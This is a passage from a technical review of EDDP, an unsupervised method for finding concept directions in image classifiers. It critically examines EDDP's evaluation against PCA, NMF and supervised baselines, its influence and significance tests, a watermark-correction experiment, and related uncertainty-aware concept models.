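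A more likely cause is the final joint training stage, which EDDP-U skips. The constrained move requires inverting the matrix WᵀŜ, which can turn small errors into large ones if some directions are nearly dependent on others. With 1,536 or 1,792 detectors, the constrained sets have lower redundancy than EDDP-U, so the problem seems specific to the full-size set. It would take a repeated run to tell whether it is systematic.

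Comparisons between sizes on this network also need caution because the researchers used a first-stage learning rate of 0.01 for 1,792 detectors and 0.001 for the other two sizes. The middle set has the highest precision and AP but the lowest S2, and the learning rate could explain either result.

### PCA's higher S1 on EfficientNet

On EfficientNet, PCA has a higher S1, the sum of the detectors' IoUs, than EDDP at all three sizes. With 1,120 detectors, PCA's S1 is 42.3 and EDDP-U's is 31.4. But PCA's S2 is 2.7, while EDDP-U's is 16.5.

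PCA's S1 is large because it adds up many small values. Its detectors have an average IoU of 0.038, and only 175 of the 1,120 pass the 0.04 cut-off. Those 175 have 34 distinct labels, and 81 of them share four labels, all for object parts. EDDP-U has 225 passing detectors with 118 distinct labels.

The thresholds help PCA in this comparison. Each PCA detector fires on about 2.2% of the patches, and each EDDP-U detector on about 0.14%. For a label that applies to 5% of the patches, the highest possible IoU is therefore 0.44 for a PCA detector and 0.03 for an EDDP-U detector. Firing more often also raises the IoU a detector can reach by chance. A detector that fired at random on 2.2% of the patches would have an IoU of about 0.02, half of PCA's average, for a label that applies to a fifth of them.

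EDDP's average precision and recall on this network do not match its average IoU, which suggests that the precision and recall averages leave out detectors that rarely fire. If so, EDDP's lead in precision applies to only some of its detectors.

The count of interpretable detectors can be misleading under the same rule. On VGG16, 411 of PCA's 448 detectors pass the cut-off, more than for any other method in the table, but they cover only 34 distinct labels and have an average precision of 0.28.

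### How the baselines differ from published methods

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared EDDP with plain PCA and NMF, run on embeddings from all classes, rather than with the full published methods that use them. Those methods mostly analyse the images of one class at a time, while EDDP looks for concepts in all images together, so the researchers considered a direct comparison unfair or infeasible. They acknowledge that PCA and NMF may be less effective when applied to all classes together.

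The PCA baseline also leaves out later steps. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), from the same group as the PCA quantile, describes a method with three phases:

1. Apply singular value decomposition to a layer's activations.
2. Rank the resulting directions by how strongly the classifier's output responds to them.
3. Keep the top-ranked directions and refine them to isolate unique concepts.

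The baseline corresponds to the first phase. The ranking uses gradients of a particular class score, so the researchers would have had to adapt it. Ranking alone would not help a full-size set, because it changes only the order of the directions. But the published method keeps only the best-ranked directions, and a short refined list could have much higher average precision than all 448 or 1,792. PCA's directions score poorly as detectors, but on four of the five networks they affect the classifier's output more than EDDP's do.

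The NMF baseline omits CRAFT's recursive step, which splits concepts that look like mixtures. It also learned from coarser data than EDDP, which used individual patches. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers averaged each image's grid down to 2 by 2 cells before learning the NMF factors, a reduction they liken to CRAFT's. Each averaged cell covers about a quarter of the image and usually mixes several concepts. NMF might have found more specific directions from individual patches, but the researchers didn't test how much the averaging worsened its results.

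Finally, the researchers set EDDP's cluster sizes from the statistics of the concept datasets, which gave it an advantage over the baselines, whose quantiles came from other papers. Choosing each method's thresholds with labels would have made the comparison fairer, but the researchers did this only for EDDP, when they compared it with supervised detectors.

### Detectors trained with labels

That comparison uses ResNet18 and 512 EDDP-C detectors. The researchers used the IBD method to train supervised detectors for the labels assigned to EDDP's detectors. They also tested two changes to EDDP's set. One merged all detectors with the same label. The other kept the directions but used labels to choose the thresholds that give the best F1.

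| Detectors | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, trained with labels | 0.95 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| EDDP-C | 0.86 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| EDDP-C, merged by label | – | – | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| EDDP-C, new thresholds | – | – | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

EDDP nearly matches IBD's precision without using any labels, although its precision varies more across detectors (a standard deviation of 0.24, against 0.13 for IBD). EDDP has much lower recall. Its detectors find 20% of the patches that carry their label, compared with 60% for IBD's.

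Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that EDDP's strict sparsity objective may be responsible, and the firing rates support this. IBD's S1 and average IoU imply that it had about 270 detectors, each firing on about 1.1% of the patches. EDDP's 512 detectors each fire on 0.25%. IBD trains each detector separately, so its detectors for "kitchen", "stove" and a material can all respond to a patch from a kitchen cooker without penalty. EDDP's loss rises when several detectors respond, so only one tends to respond, and the patch then counts as a miss for detectors with the other labels. The limit on cluster size further lowers recall for common concepts.

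Merging recovers part of the missing recall and raises AP from 0.47 to 0.53. Some of the rise in AP may come from the averaging, since a label with ten detectors counts ten times before merging and once afterwards.

The new thresholds raise F1 from 0.29 to 0.49, which closes about half of the gap to IBD's 0.68, so about half of that gap is due to the cut-off. The other half must come from the directions, as must the whole difference in AP, which does not depend on the threshold. The new thresholds also lower precision from 0.81 to 0.60, whereas IBD combines high precision with much higher recall. IBD's AP of 0.77 is close to the 0.784 that Zhou and colleagues published for ResNet18 in 2018, so the supervised detectors appear to be a sound reference.

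By the earlier calculation, detectors firing independently at a redundancy of 3.08 would cover 95% of the patches, the same as IBD. Detectors that follow human labels therefore spread over the dataset about as well as independent ones. Neurons, PCA and NMF spread much worse, and EDDP spreads somewhat better on this network.

The result also weakens the suggestion by Doumanoglou and colleagues in 2023 that one supervised direction per concept might be too few. This time IBD learned only labels that an unsupervised method had already found, and it scored higher than EDDP on both S1 (54.7 against 50.3) and S2 (54.7 against 37.0) with about half as many detectors. For these labels, one supervised direction outlines a concept better than the best of EDDP's several directions.

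## Whether the classifier uses the detected concepts

Precision, AP and coverage measure how well detectors identify concepts from the embeddings. These scores don't depend on the layers above the embeddings, so a detector can be perfectly accurate even if its concept never affects the classifier's prediction.

Suppose an embedding has two entries, the amount of sand and the amount of red, and a network computes two class scores from them:

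beach = 2·sand + red, office = −sand + red.

A detector with w = (0, 1) measures the amount of red exactly. But adding one unit of red raises both scores by 1, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the class probabilities don't change.

Real networks can encode many concepts that don't affect the classifier's output. ResNet18 averages its embeddings and computes 365 class scores from the 512 entries of the average. The class probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, which can depend on at most 364 dimensions, so at least 148 dimensions have no effect on the probabilities.

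### Moving embeddings along a concept direction

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, developed a test of influence called Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). It moves an image's embeddings X a fixed distance α along a concept direction v of length 1, and measures the change in the probability of class k:

change = f_k(X + αv) − f_k(X).

Kim and colleagues used the gradient, which describes how the prediction changes over only a very small step. To compare this approach with their own method, RCAV, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on lymph-node images in which they had raised the contrast of cancerous tissue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. RCAV correctly ranked 92% of image pairs by sensitivity to this change, while the gradient method ranked 45% correctly, no better than guessing.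 On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, the figures were closer, at 64% for RCAV and 53% for the gradient method.

RCAV's score for a class depends on how often the probability rises, regardless of the size of the change. On the scale that Doumanoglou and colleagues use, the score is 1 if the probability rises in every image, −1 if it falls in every image, and 0 if it rises and falls equally often. For example, a rise in 90 of 100 kitchen images gives S = 2·0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

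Even meaningless directions usually have scores other than zero, so Pfau and colleagues compare each concept's score with those of noise directions. They make each noise direction by shuffling the concept labels among the images and training a new linear classifier. The p-value is the share of noise directions whose score is at least as far from zero as the concept's score. They checked this method on combinations that should be unrelated, such as colours and the class "apron" or textures and "great white shark". The t-test used in earlier work gave a significant result every time. The shuffling test did so in 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests, and in none after a correction for the number of tests.

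Pfau and colleagues move embeddings along the classifier's weights, which are a decoding direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues move along the encoding direction instead, as Pahde and colleagues recommend, and add a step of length 5 to every patch of the image.

### Average influence on the five networks

The average influence of a set is the mean of |S| over all its directions and all classes. The table gives this average for the middle-sized sets and for the full set of neurons.

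| Network | Neurons | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

EDDP's directions have lower average influence than the baselines on most networks, but the gap is wide only on ResNet18. The gap is 0.01 or 0.02 on EfficientNet and Inception-v3, and on ResNet50 EDDP-U matches neurons and NMF. On VGG16, both versions of EDDP have higher average influence than the baselines.

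Average influence does not penalise a direction merely for targeting few classes. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that directions that are hard to interpret mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while a direction for a single concept affects only a few. This is plausible as a description of networks, but it does not explain these scores well. Suppose a direction raised only the score for "kitchen" on ResNet18 and left the other 364 scores unchanged. The probability of "kitchen" would rise in every image and all the other probabilities would fall, because they have to add up to one. Every class would have a score of 1 or −1, and the direction would get the highest possible average influence. Small side effects on the other classes could lower the average.

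The results on VGG16 also contradict the explanation. On that network, PCA's detectors are much less precise than EDDP-U's, yet EDDP-U's directions have more influence. A direct test would count how many classes each direction affects for both EDDP and the baselines, but the researchers report these counts only for EDDP.

The high values on most networks probably reflect how influence is calculated. In a network that averages its embeddings and takes weighted sums, a step of length 5 along ŝ changes the score of class k by 5·(u_k·ŝ) in every image, where u_k is the weight vector of the class. Even if the changes are tiny, the class with the largest change gains probability in every image and the class with the smallest change loses it. With only two classes, any direction that changes their scores by different amounts would have an average influence of 1. The paper does not give the average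 influence of random directions, which is needed as a baseline.

### Which loss produces the influential directions

One other score counts the directions that have a statistically significant effect on at least one class, and another counts the direction-class pairs with a significant effect. EDDP-C scores higher than EDDP-U on both counts for all three networks tested, which Doumanoglou and colleagues credit to the constrained uncertainty loss. But EDDP-C also includes the filter-signal orthogonality loss, and the appendix separates the effects of the two losses. The table gives the number of influential directions, with the number of significant pairs in brackets, for sets of 448, 1,120 and 1,792 directions.

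| Losses | ResNet18 | EfficientNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty loss | 291 (2,104) | 93 (216) | 370 (548) |
| Unconstrained (EDDP-U) | 264 (1,565) | 107 (243) | 393 (570) |
| Constrained only | 322 (2,285) | 426 (714) | 1,154 (2,250) |
| Unconstrained and orthogonality | 296 (1,786) | 668 (1,445) | 1,676 (7,946) |
| Constrained and orthogonality (EDDP-C) | 296 (1,892) | 673 (1,484) | 1,353 (3,913) |

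On EfficientNet, replacing the unconstrained loss with the constrained one raises the number of influential directions from 107 to 426. Adding orthogonality to the unconstrained loss instead raises it to 668, and using the constrained loss as well adds only 5 more. On ResNet50, the unconstrained loss with orthogonality gives 1,676 influential directions, compared with 1,353 for EDDP-C, and twice as many significant pairs. Either change helps on these two networks, but orthogonality helps more, and the constrained loss then adds little or nothing. The final stage of joint training, which EDDP-U skips, could also account for part of the increase.

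ResNet18 does not fit this pattern, because the set without any uncertainty loss has more significant pairs than either EDDP-U or EDDP-C. The paper also gives two different results for EDDP-C on this network, with 296 directions and 1,892 pairs in the appendix but 304 and 1,692 in the main text. If the researchers ran the test twice on the same directions, its randomness alone can shift the number of pairs by 200, which is more than EDDP-C's 127-pair lead over EDDP-U in the main text.

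A more basic problem with the significance test is that its p-values are too coarse for its threshold. Doumanoglou and colleagues use 100 noise directions per detector, so a p-value can only be a multiple of 0.01. They divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of detectors times the number of classes, which on ResNet18 is 448 × 365 = 163,520. This lowers the threshold to about 0.0000003, so a direction passes only if it beats all 100 noise directions and gets a p-value of 0.

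A direction no different from the noise would pass this test about once in 101 tries. Over 163,520 pairs, that would produce about 1,600 false positives, which is close to the numbers in the table. Ties lower the expected number, because a noise direction with an equal score blocks significance. Even so, the ResNet18 counts are weak evidence that any particular direction matters. Applying the correction properly would require over three million noise directions per detector.

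Ties may also distort the comparison between losses. If a class's probability rises in every image, S is 1, but the effect is not significant if even one of the 100 noise directions also scores 1 or −1. Such ties could be common on networks where the average |S| is around 0.9. On ResNet50, adding orthogonality to the unconstrained loss quadruples the number of influential directions while the average influence falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The noise directions may have changed as much as the real ones, since the researchers make a new set for each detector.

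### What the orthogonality loss costs

The next table shows the effect of adding the orthogonality loss when training EDDP-U's detectors, again for the middle-sized sets. S1 is the sum of the detectors' IoUs.

| Network | S1 without | S1 with | Mean IoU without | Mean IoU with | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet | 31.4 | 29.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
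| Inception-v3 | 210.4 | 173.2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| VGG16 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| ResNet50 | 162.9 | 109.4 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The detectors are clearly worse at outlining their concepts on three networks, and S1 falls by 18% to 33%. S1 falls further for full-size sets, by 42% on ResNet50 and 46% on Inception-v3. On VGG16, the constrained loss recovers about half of the drop in S1, which is a better argument for using it than the counts of influential directions.

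The trade-off therefore differs greatly between networks. EfficientNet gains six times as many influential directions with a 6% drop in S1, while ResNet50 gains four times as many with a drop of a third. Doumanoglou and colleagues do not give the counts for VGG16 or Inception-v3.

### Checking the encoding directions with altered images

An influence test is reliable only if the direction it uses is accurate, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked theirs with activation maximisation, which alters an image's pixels to raise a detector's reading. For each detector, they altered 10 images in 40 steps, recorded the embeddings every five steps, fitted a straight line through them and compared the line's direction with ŝ.

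About 90% of the cosines were above 0.7, far more than random directions would give. This held with and without the orthogonality loss.

However, random directions are a lenient comparison. Embeddings after a ReLU have no negative entries, and making a picture more vivid could raise many entries at once. Two directions whose entries are mostly positive can have a high cosine similarity. For example, it is 0.8 for (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The researchers do not report a comparison of each fitted line with the encoding directions of other detectors, which would show how much of the agreement is specific to the concept.

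The test also covers only the layers below the embeddings. It measures how a change in the picture moves the embedding, so a concept could pass perfectly even if the classifier did not use it.

### Comparison with directions from labelled images

Pahde and colleagues define a concept's Pattern-CAV as the difference between the average embeddings with and without the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared Pattern-CAVs with the 512 directions of EDDP-C on ResNet18. The Pattern-CAV was significantly more influential than the EDDP directions with the same label in 34% of label-class pairs. Because this is below 50%, they conclude that EDDP's directions have more influence.

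But the right reference point is below 50%. With the thresholds used, a Pattern-CAV wins only if its score is further from zero than that of every EDDP direction with the same label. If all the directions were equally influential, it would win half the time against one direction but only a quarter of the time against three. EDDP-C's 407 interpretable detectors share 269 labels, or about 1.5 per label, so a result between 40% and 50% would indicate equal influence. Ties count against the Pattern-CAV and lower the expected figure further, so a result of 34% is compatible with little or no difference in influence.

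### Concept contribution maps

The two directions together can also break down a single prediction. For a network that averages its embeddings, Doumanoglou and colleagues calculate how much concept i in patch p contributes to the score of class k as

contribution = (u_k·ŝᵢ) · (reading in the patch − reading in the baseline).

A concept's contribution is the product of two factors. The first, u_k·ŝᵢ, uses the encoding direction and is the same for all images. The second, the detector's reading relative to a baseline, uses the decoding direction and varies from patch to patch. The baseline is an artificial image, made by moving the patches to where the detectors' boundaries meet, for which the prediction is uncertain. If u_k·ŝᵢ is 0.5 and the reading is 3 above the baseline, the contribution is 1.5. It is also 1.5 if u_k·ŝᵢ is −0.5 and the reading is 3 below the baseline, so the absence of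 a concept can support a class. Plotting the contributions over the image gives a concept contribution map.

In one example, ResNet18 gives a photograph a score of 19.7 for "baseball field". The largest positive contributions come from the concepts "batter's box" and "baseball stadium" and from the absence of "train" and "forest road". Only 0.28 of the score remains unexplained.

The example uses 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space, and any 512 independent directions can account for the whole score, so the small remainder is not evidence that the concepts are the right ones. The stability of the individual contributions is more informative. Each detector also responds slightly to other concepts' signals, so the breakdown needs a correction term for each concept. The correction reverses the sign of the contribution for 8 of 17 concepts that the researchers name. "Train" is one of the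 8, so its place among the main reasons for the prediction depends on the correction.

### Editing concepts to change a prediction

Doumanoglou and colleagues also edited embeddings directly. ResNet18 classified one photograph as "driveway" with 69% confidence. When they replaced the encoding of the road with that of a building, the prediction became "apartment building" at 22%, and when they replaced the building with an airplane, it became "runway" at 57%. In both cases, removing the original concept without adding another did not change the predicted class. The results make sense, but two chosen examples do not show how often such edits work.

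A test with a deliberately planted flaw gives stronger evidence. The researchers stamped the word "rook" in the corner of half the rook pictures in a training set, then trained a small network on the set to recognise bishops, knights and rooks in 85-by-85-pixel pictures. The network correctly classified 93% of unstamped test pictures. When the researchers stamped the word on every test picture, the network labelled them all as rooks and its accuracy fell to 34%.

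One of six EDDP detectors trained on the network's last convolutional layer, which has 16 dimensions, found the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. Its encoding direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the Pattern-CAV for the watermark. RCAV gave scores of 1 for "rook" and −1 for the other two classes. The signs are informative, but in a network like this one, almost any direction would give scores of 1 or −1 for at least two of the three classes.

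To correct the network without retraining it, the researchers changed each patch to

x′ = ReLU(x − y·k·ŝ),

where y is the output of the watermark detector and k is the distance that brings the reading down to its average in patches without the watermark. Patches in which the detector does not respond hardly change.

| Test pictures | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Without watermark | 0.93 | 0.92 |
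| With watermark | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The correction recovers about half of the lost accuracy. The corrected classifier still labels 30% of watermarked bishops as rooks, and it now misses 27% of watermarked rooks. The correction also lowers accuracy on ordinary rooks from 92% to 82%, while accuracy on knights improves. The test set has only about 63 pictures, so the gain of 31 percentage points is about 20 pictures.

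The researchers repeated the correction with ten random directions in place of ŝ. Nine had no effect and one raised accuracy by 15 points. The decoding direction w also had no effect, which is good evidence that finding a concept and removing it require different directions. The random directions are a weaker comparison, because a step of the same length along most of them would barely lower the watermark reading.

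This is the clearest case in which an EDDP direction matches something the classifier uses. It is also much easier than usual, because the researchers had planted the flaw, knew which detector to look for, and needed only six detectors. An engineer with 512 detectors and an unknown flaw would first have to notice that one of the detectors was suspicious.

### Whether an explanation reproduces the classifier's output

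In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if its concepts and their stated importance are enough to reproduce the classifier's output. Many earlier studies instead deleted the most important concepts and measured how much the prediction worsened. Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons to distrust this method. First, it is unclear what value represents a deleted concept, since zero may leave some of the concept in place or alter others. Second, the altered input may be unlike anything from a real image, and a network's response to such inputs can be unrelated to its normal behaviour.

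Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts each class score as a weighted sum of the concept readings, using the explanation's importance values as weights. Without changing the image or its embeddings, it then compares the predicted and actual scores for all classes, both directly and as probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

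They tested the measure on a perfect explanation, the weights of the network's own last layer, and then randomised that explanation in stages. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 when the importance values were random, and to 0.883 when the directions were random too. One older measure still gave a perfect result when the importance values were random, and another gave better results for the fully random explanation than for the perfect one.

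They then tested seven unsupervised methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet50 they had fine-tuned to classify objects. MCD and HU-MCD describe each concept with several directions, and a sparse autoencoder rebuilds embeddings from a few active directions. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that preserve the classifier's accuracy.

| Explanation | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
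|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| NMF by class (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT (Fel and colleagues) | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| SVD (Graziani and colleagues) | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random directions and importance | 0.883 | 1.3% |

CRAFT picks the right class 90.6% of the time, but its probability error is about the same as that of a random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. They attribute much of the error to methods that learn concepts from images of one class and then use them to describe images of all the others. EDDP learns one set of concepts from all images, so it should avoid this problem, but they did not test it.

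Their objections to deletion also apply to several of the tests above. RCAV adds a concept to every patch, but no real photograph shows a sink in all 49 positions. This matters less for ResNet18, whose class scores are weighted sums, so the same rule applies to unusual embeddings as to ordinary ones. VGG16 has three further layers above the embeddings, and its response to a step of length 5 may be less predictable. Of the five networks, only VGG16 has such layers, and only on VGG16 does EDDP lead in average influence, so that lead could come from the way the test moves the embeddings. The objections apply less to the chess correction, because it moves only the patches with a watermark, and moves them to a reading typical of patches without one.

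The contribution maps already express a class score as a weighted sum of concepts, so SURF could evaluate them with little change. Any full-size set of independent directions would score almost perfectly with the correction term included, so the evaluation would be more useful for a smaller set, or for the detectors' readings without the correction. The sign changes in the baseball example suggest that the uncorrected readings could have a sizeable error.

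## Other training methods that use uncertainty

EDDP uses a classifier's uncertainty to train concept detectors for that classifier. Other methods deal with other kinds of uncertainty, such as whether an image shows a concept or how much the concept matters to the prediction. Many of them involve concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict a list of named concepts for the whole image and then predict the class from those concepts. These models usually need concept labels for training, but a person can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the class prediction changes.

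### A distribution for each concept

If a detector outputs 0.5, it may have found no evidence about the concept or strong evidence on both sides. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, separate these cases. Their skin-disease model, evi-CEM, produces two numbers for each concept: α, the evidence that it is present, and β, the evidence that it is absent. Both are at least 1. Together they define a Beta distribution over the probability that the concept is present, with mean p and uncertainty u:

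p = α/(α + β) and u = 2/(α + β).

With α = β = 1, p is 0.5 and u is 1. With α = β = 10, p is still 0.5 but u is only 0.1. If the concept is present, the loss is

ψ(α + β) − ψ(α) + log β + (1 − β)/β,

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. If the concept is absent, α and β trade places. The first two terms are the average cross-entropy over the distribution. The other two penalise evidence for the wrong answer and are zero when β = 1. For a concept that is present, the loss is 0.11 with α = 9 and β = 1, 1 with no evidence either way, and 4.14 with α = 1 and β = 9. Training adds these losses for all concepts to the cross-entropy of the diagnosis.

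Gao and colleagues used 3,218 images that dermatologists had labeled for 22 concepts. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it.

| Model | Concept AUC | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 69.15 | 78.42 | 54.46 | 76.37 |
| Concept embedding model | 71.00 | 78.96 | 54.95 | 78.63 |
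| ProbCBM | 74.60 | 88.49 | 57.01 | 73.00 |
| evi-CEM | 80.45 | 90.33 | 64.99 | 77.33 |

The concept embedding model is the closest comparison for evi-CEM, which adds the evidence to the same basic design. Evi-CEM's gain in concept AUC over that model is far larger than the variation between runs, but the diagnosis did not clearly improve. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probabilistic embedding, and its uncertainty rises when something hides the relevant part of the image, according to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026).

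Gao and colleagues did not report precision, AP, coverage or redundancy. AUC cannot replace AP, because a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 no matter how rare the concept is. A concept found in 2% of images could have an AUC of 0.8 but a low AP.

They also trained evi-CEM on concept labels from a model that matches images with text. They flagged concepts with an uncertainty u of at least 0.6, collected 50 positive and 50 negative images for each, and used these to correct the labels. Concept AUC rose from 72.9 to 78.6. They did not compare this with correcting randomly chosen concepts, so the extra labels alone may explain the gain. They tested the uncertainty better when they corrected concept predictions by hand, because they compared two orders of correction. Starting with the most uncertain concepts improved the diagnosis faster than a random order did.

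The evi-CEM loss has no term that directly ties u to mistakes. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, add one:

−e log u − (1 − e) log(1 − u),

where e is 1 if the concept prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. This aligns uncertainty with labelled errors, whereas EDDP aligns it with the classifier's own uncertainty. ReCBM then uses confident concepts to correct uncertain ones, based on learned relations such as "implies" and "excludes". When the researchers deleted or flipped concept predictions, ReCBM's average accuracy over all levels of damage was 73.5%, compared with 53.4% for the next best model. But they set u to 1 for every damaged concept, so ReCBM did not have to find the errors itself.

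The main scores for ReCBM are concept and task accuracy, not precision, AP or coverage. Sui and colleagues discuss "concept redundancy", but they mean that the model can reconstruct some concepts from the others.

### A test of uncertainty as a signal of wrong labels

*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether evi-CEM's uncertainty can find wrong concept labels. It uses the same skin-image collection and first checks whether the collection's labels depend on skin tone. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators marked erythema (reddening of the skin) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. The same ratio was 6.2 for darkened patches and 4.5 for lightened patches. Annotators may have missed erythema on dark skin because it is harder to see there, while the differences in pigmentation may be partly real.

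After removing near-duplicates, the researchers trained evi-CEM on 2,217 images. The model learned the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema on images outside its training set.

They then took 643 images that the dataset labels as having no erythema and that have captions checked by dermatologists. In 188 of them, the caption mentions erythema, so the label may be wrong. A useful error signal should rank these 188 images above the other 455. They compared each signal with a baseline that ignores the image and uses only how often annotators marked erythema for the disease in the image. The table gives the AUC of each ranking.

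| Concept and images | Possible omissions | Disease only | Uncertainty u | Training margin | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythema, all | 188 of 643 | 0.723 | 0.483 | 0.646 | 0.633 |
| Erythema, dark skin | 37 of 121 | 0.618 | 0.455 | 0.517 | 0.474 |
| Erythema, light skin | 83 of 273 | 0.760 | 0.486 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| Darkened patches, all | 42 of 1,604 | 0.749 | 0.664 | 0.751 | 0.672 |

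The training margin measures how well the model's predictions agree with an image's label during training. Self-confidence is the probability that a model trained without the image gives to that label.

For erythema, u did no better than chance. Li and colleagues point out that u measures how much evidence the model has, not whether the model disagrees with the label. The problem is worse when the model is confident, because α and β are both at least 1 and so u can never exceed twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. If redness is obvious and the model gives p = 0.95, u is at most 0.1. An image labeled "absent" then ranks among the least suspicious, even though its label is very likely wrong.

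The captions are an imperfect reference. Their writers saw the same photographs and may have mentioned erythema because the disease usually causes it. This would favour the disease-only baseline and could explain part of its lead, but not why u performs at chance level. The study used one model and reports AUC but not precision, AP, coverage or redundancy for the detectors.

A single uncertainty value also can't show whether the model needs more training data or the input is ambiguous. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) estimates these two sources of uncertainty separately for each concept, but tests this only on text. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a training method that uses the uncertainty of concept labels written by a language model.

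### Uncertainty about a concept's importance

Some methods explain a trained classifier by predicting each class score as a weighted sum of concept readings and treating the weights as importance. When there are many concepts, irrelevant ones can get large weights by chance. If each of 50 irrelevant concepts independently had a 5% chance of outranking the one that matters, the right concept would rank first only about 8% of the time.

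Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, address this with a method called U-ACE. The user lists concepts as words, and CLIP scores how well each image matches each word. U-ACE then looks for a direction in the classifier's embeddings whose readings follow those scores. A poor match suggests that the classifier does not encode the concept or that the images do not show it clearly, so the concept's readings get wide error bars. The regression then penalises weights on uncertain concepts. In a simplified case, the importance is approximately

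(c·w)/(c·c + λσ²),

where w is the direction that determines the class score, c is the concept's average direction, σ² is the noise in estimating that direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If c·w and c·c are both 1, the importance is 1 without noise and 0.2 when λσ² is 4. An irrelevant concept has c·w = 0, so its importance stays at zero.

A concept that is rare or missing in the images also gets an importance near zero, with high uncertainty. This avoids false claims about the concept, but a rare concept that matters could look unimportant to a user who ignores the uncertainty.

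Piratla and colleagues tested U-ACE on a ResNet18 scene classifier with 730 concept names from Broden, using images from one of two Broden sources, ADE20K or PASCAL. They ranked the concepts by importance, divided each rank by the number of concepts, and compared the results with those from a regression on human labels. For the regression's top 20 concepts, U-ACE's average error on ADE20K was 0.09, which is still about 66 places in a list of 730, while the other methods had errors of 0.13 to 0.19. On PASCAL, U-ACE's average error was 0.11, and the other methods' errors were 0.18 to 0.41.

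Switching between the two sources changed U-ACE's importance scores by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the other methods. The reference itself changed by 0.41, so it is not a reliable ground truth.

In another test, the researchers chose 40 ImageNet classes with a known misleading cue, such as a door for "doormat", and searched 2,020 candidate words. U-ACE ranked the cue among its top 50 concepts for 36 classes, compared with 31 and 29 for two other methods. The researchers acknowledge that this test measures recall and that their evidence of precision is only anecdotal. They did not measure AP, coverage or redundancy.

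The concept directions are also uncertain, because training a CAV uses a random sample of images. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that the variance falls roughly as 1/N with N random images, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many images.

### Concepts that explain why a classifier is unsure

Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, reverse EDDP's approach and use concepts to explain uncertainty. Their method has four steps:

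1. Run each image through the classifier several times with random neurons switched off, average the class probabilities, and compute the entropy.
2. Fit two bell curves to the entropies and use them to divide the images into a certain group and an uncertain group.
3. Apply NMF to patches from each group separately, which gives two sets of concept directions.
4. Vary the amount of each concept and measure how much this changes the probability that the image belongs to the uncertain group.

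In one example, a dog breed classifier labels a white wolf as a Samoyed. Concepts for a Samoyed's ears, face and legs explain the prediction, while concepts for a wolf's head, fur and legs explain the uncertainty.

Another experiment tested whether the concepts help a classifier decide which images to reject. It used 1,000 images, 40% of which were outside the classes the classifier was trained on. Over 20 runs, combining the concepts with the uncertainty score gave better accuracy on the remaining images than entropy alone. Rejecting images by their concepts alone worked better than entropy at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones.

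A second test was to filter out blurred and noisy images while keeping images of unfamiliar classes that might be useful for retraining. The concept readings had an average AUC of 88.4%, compared with 79.9% for entropy. However, unlike the entropy baseline, the concept method had help from a classifier trained to recognise noisy patches, which first picked out the noise concepts in place of a person inspecting them.

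Roberts and colleagues did not measure the concepts' precision, AP, coverage or redundancy. Redundancy would be worth checking, since separate factorisations can duplicate directions.

### Auxiliary losses that do not use uncertainty

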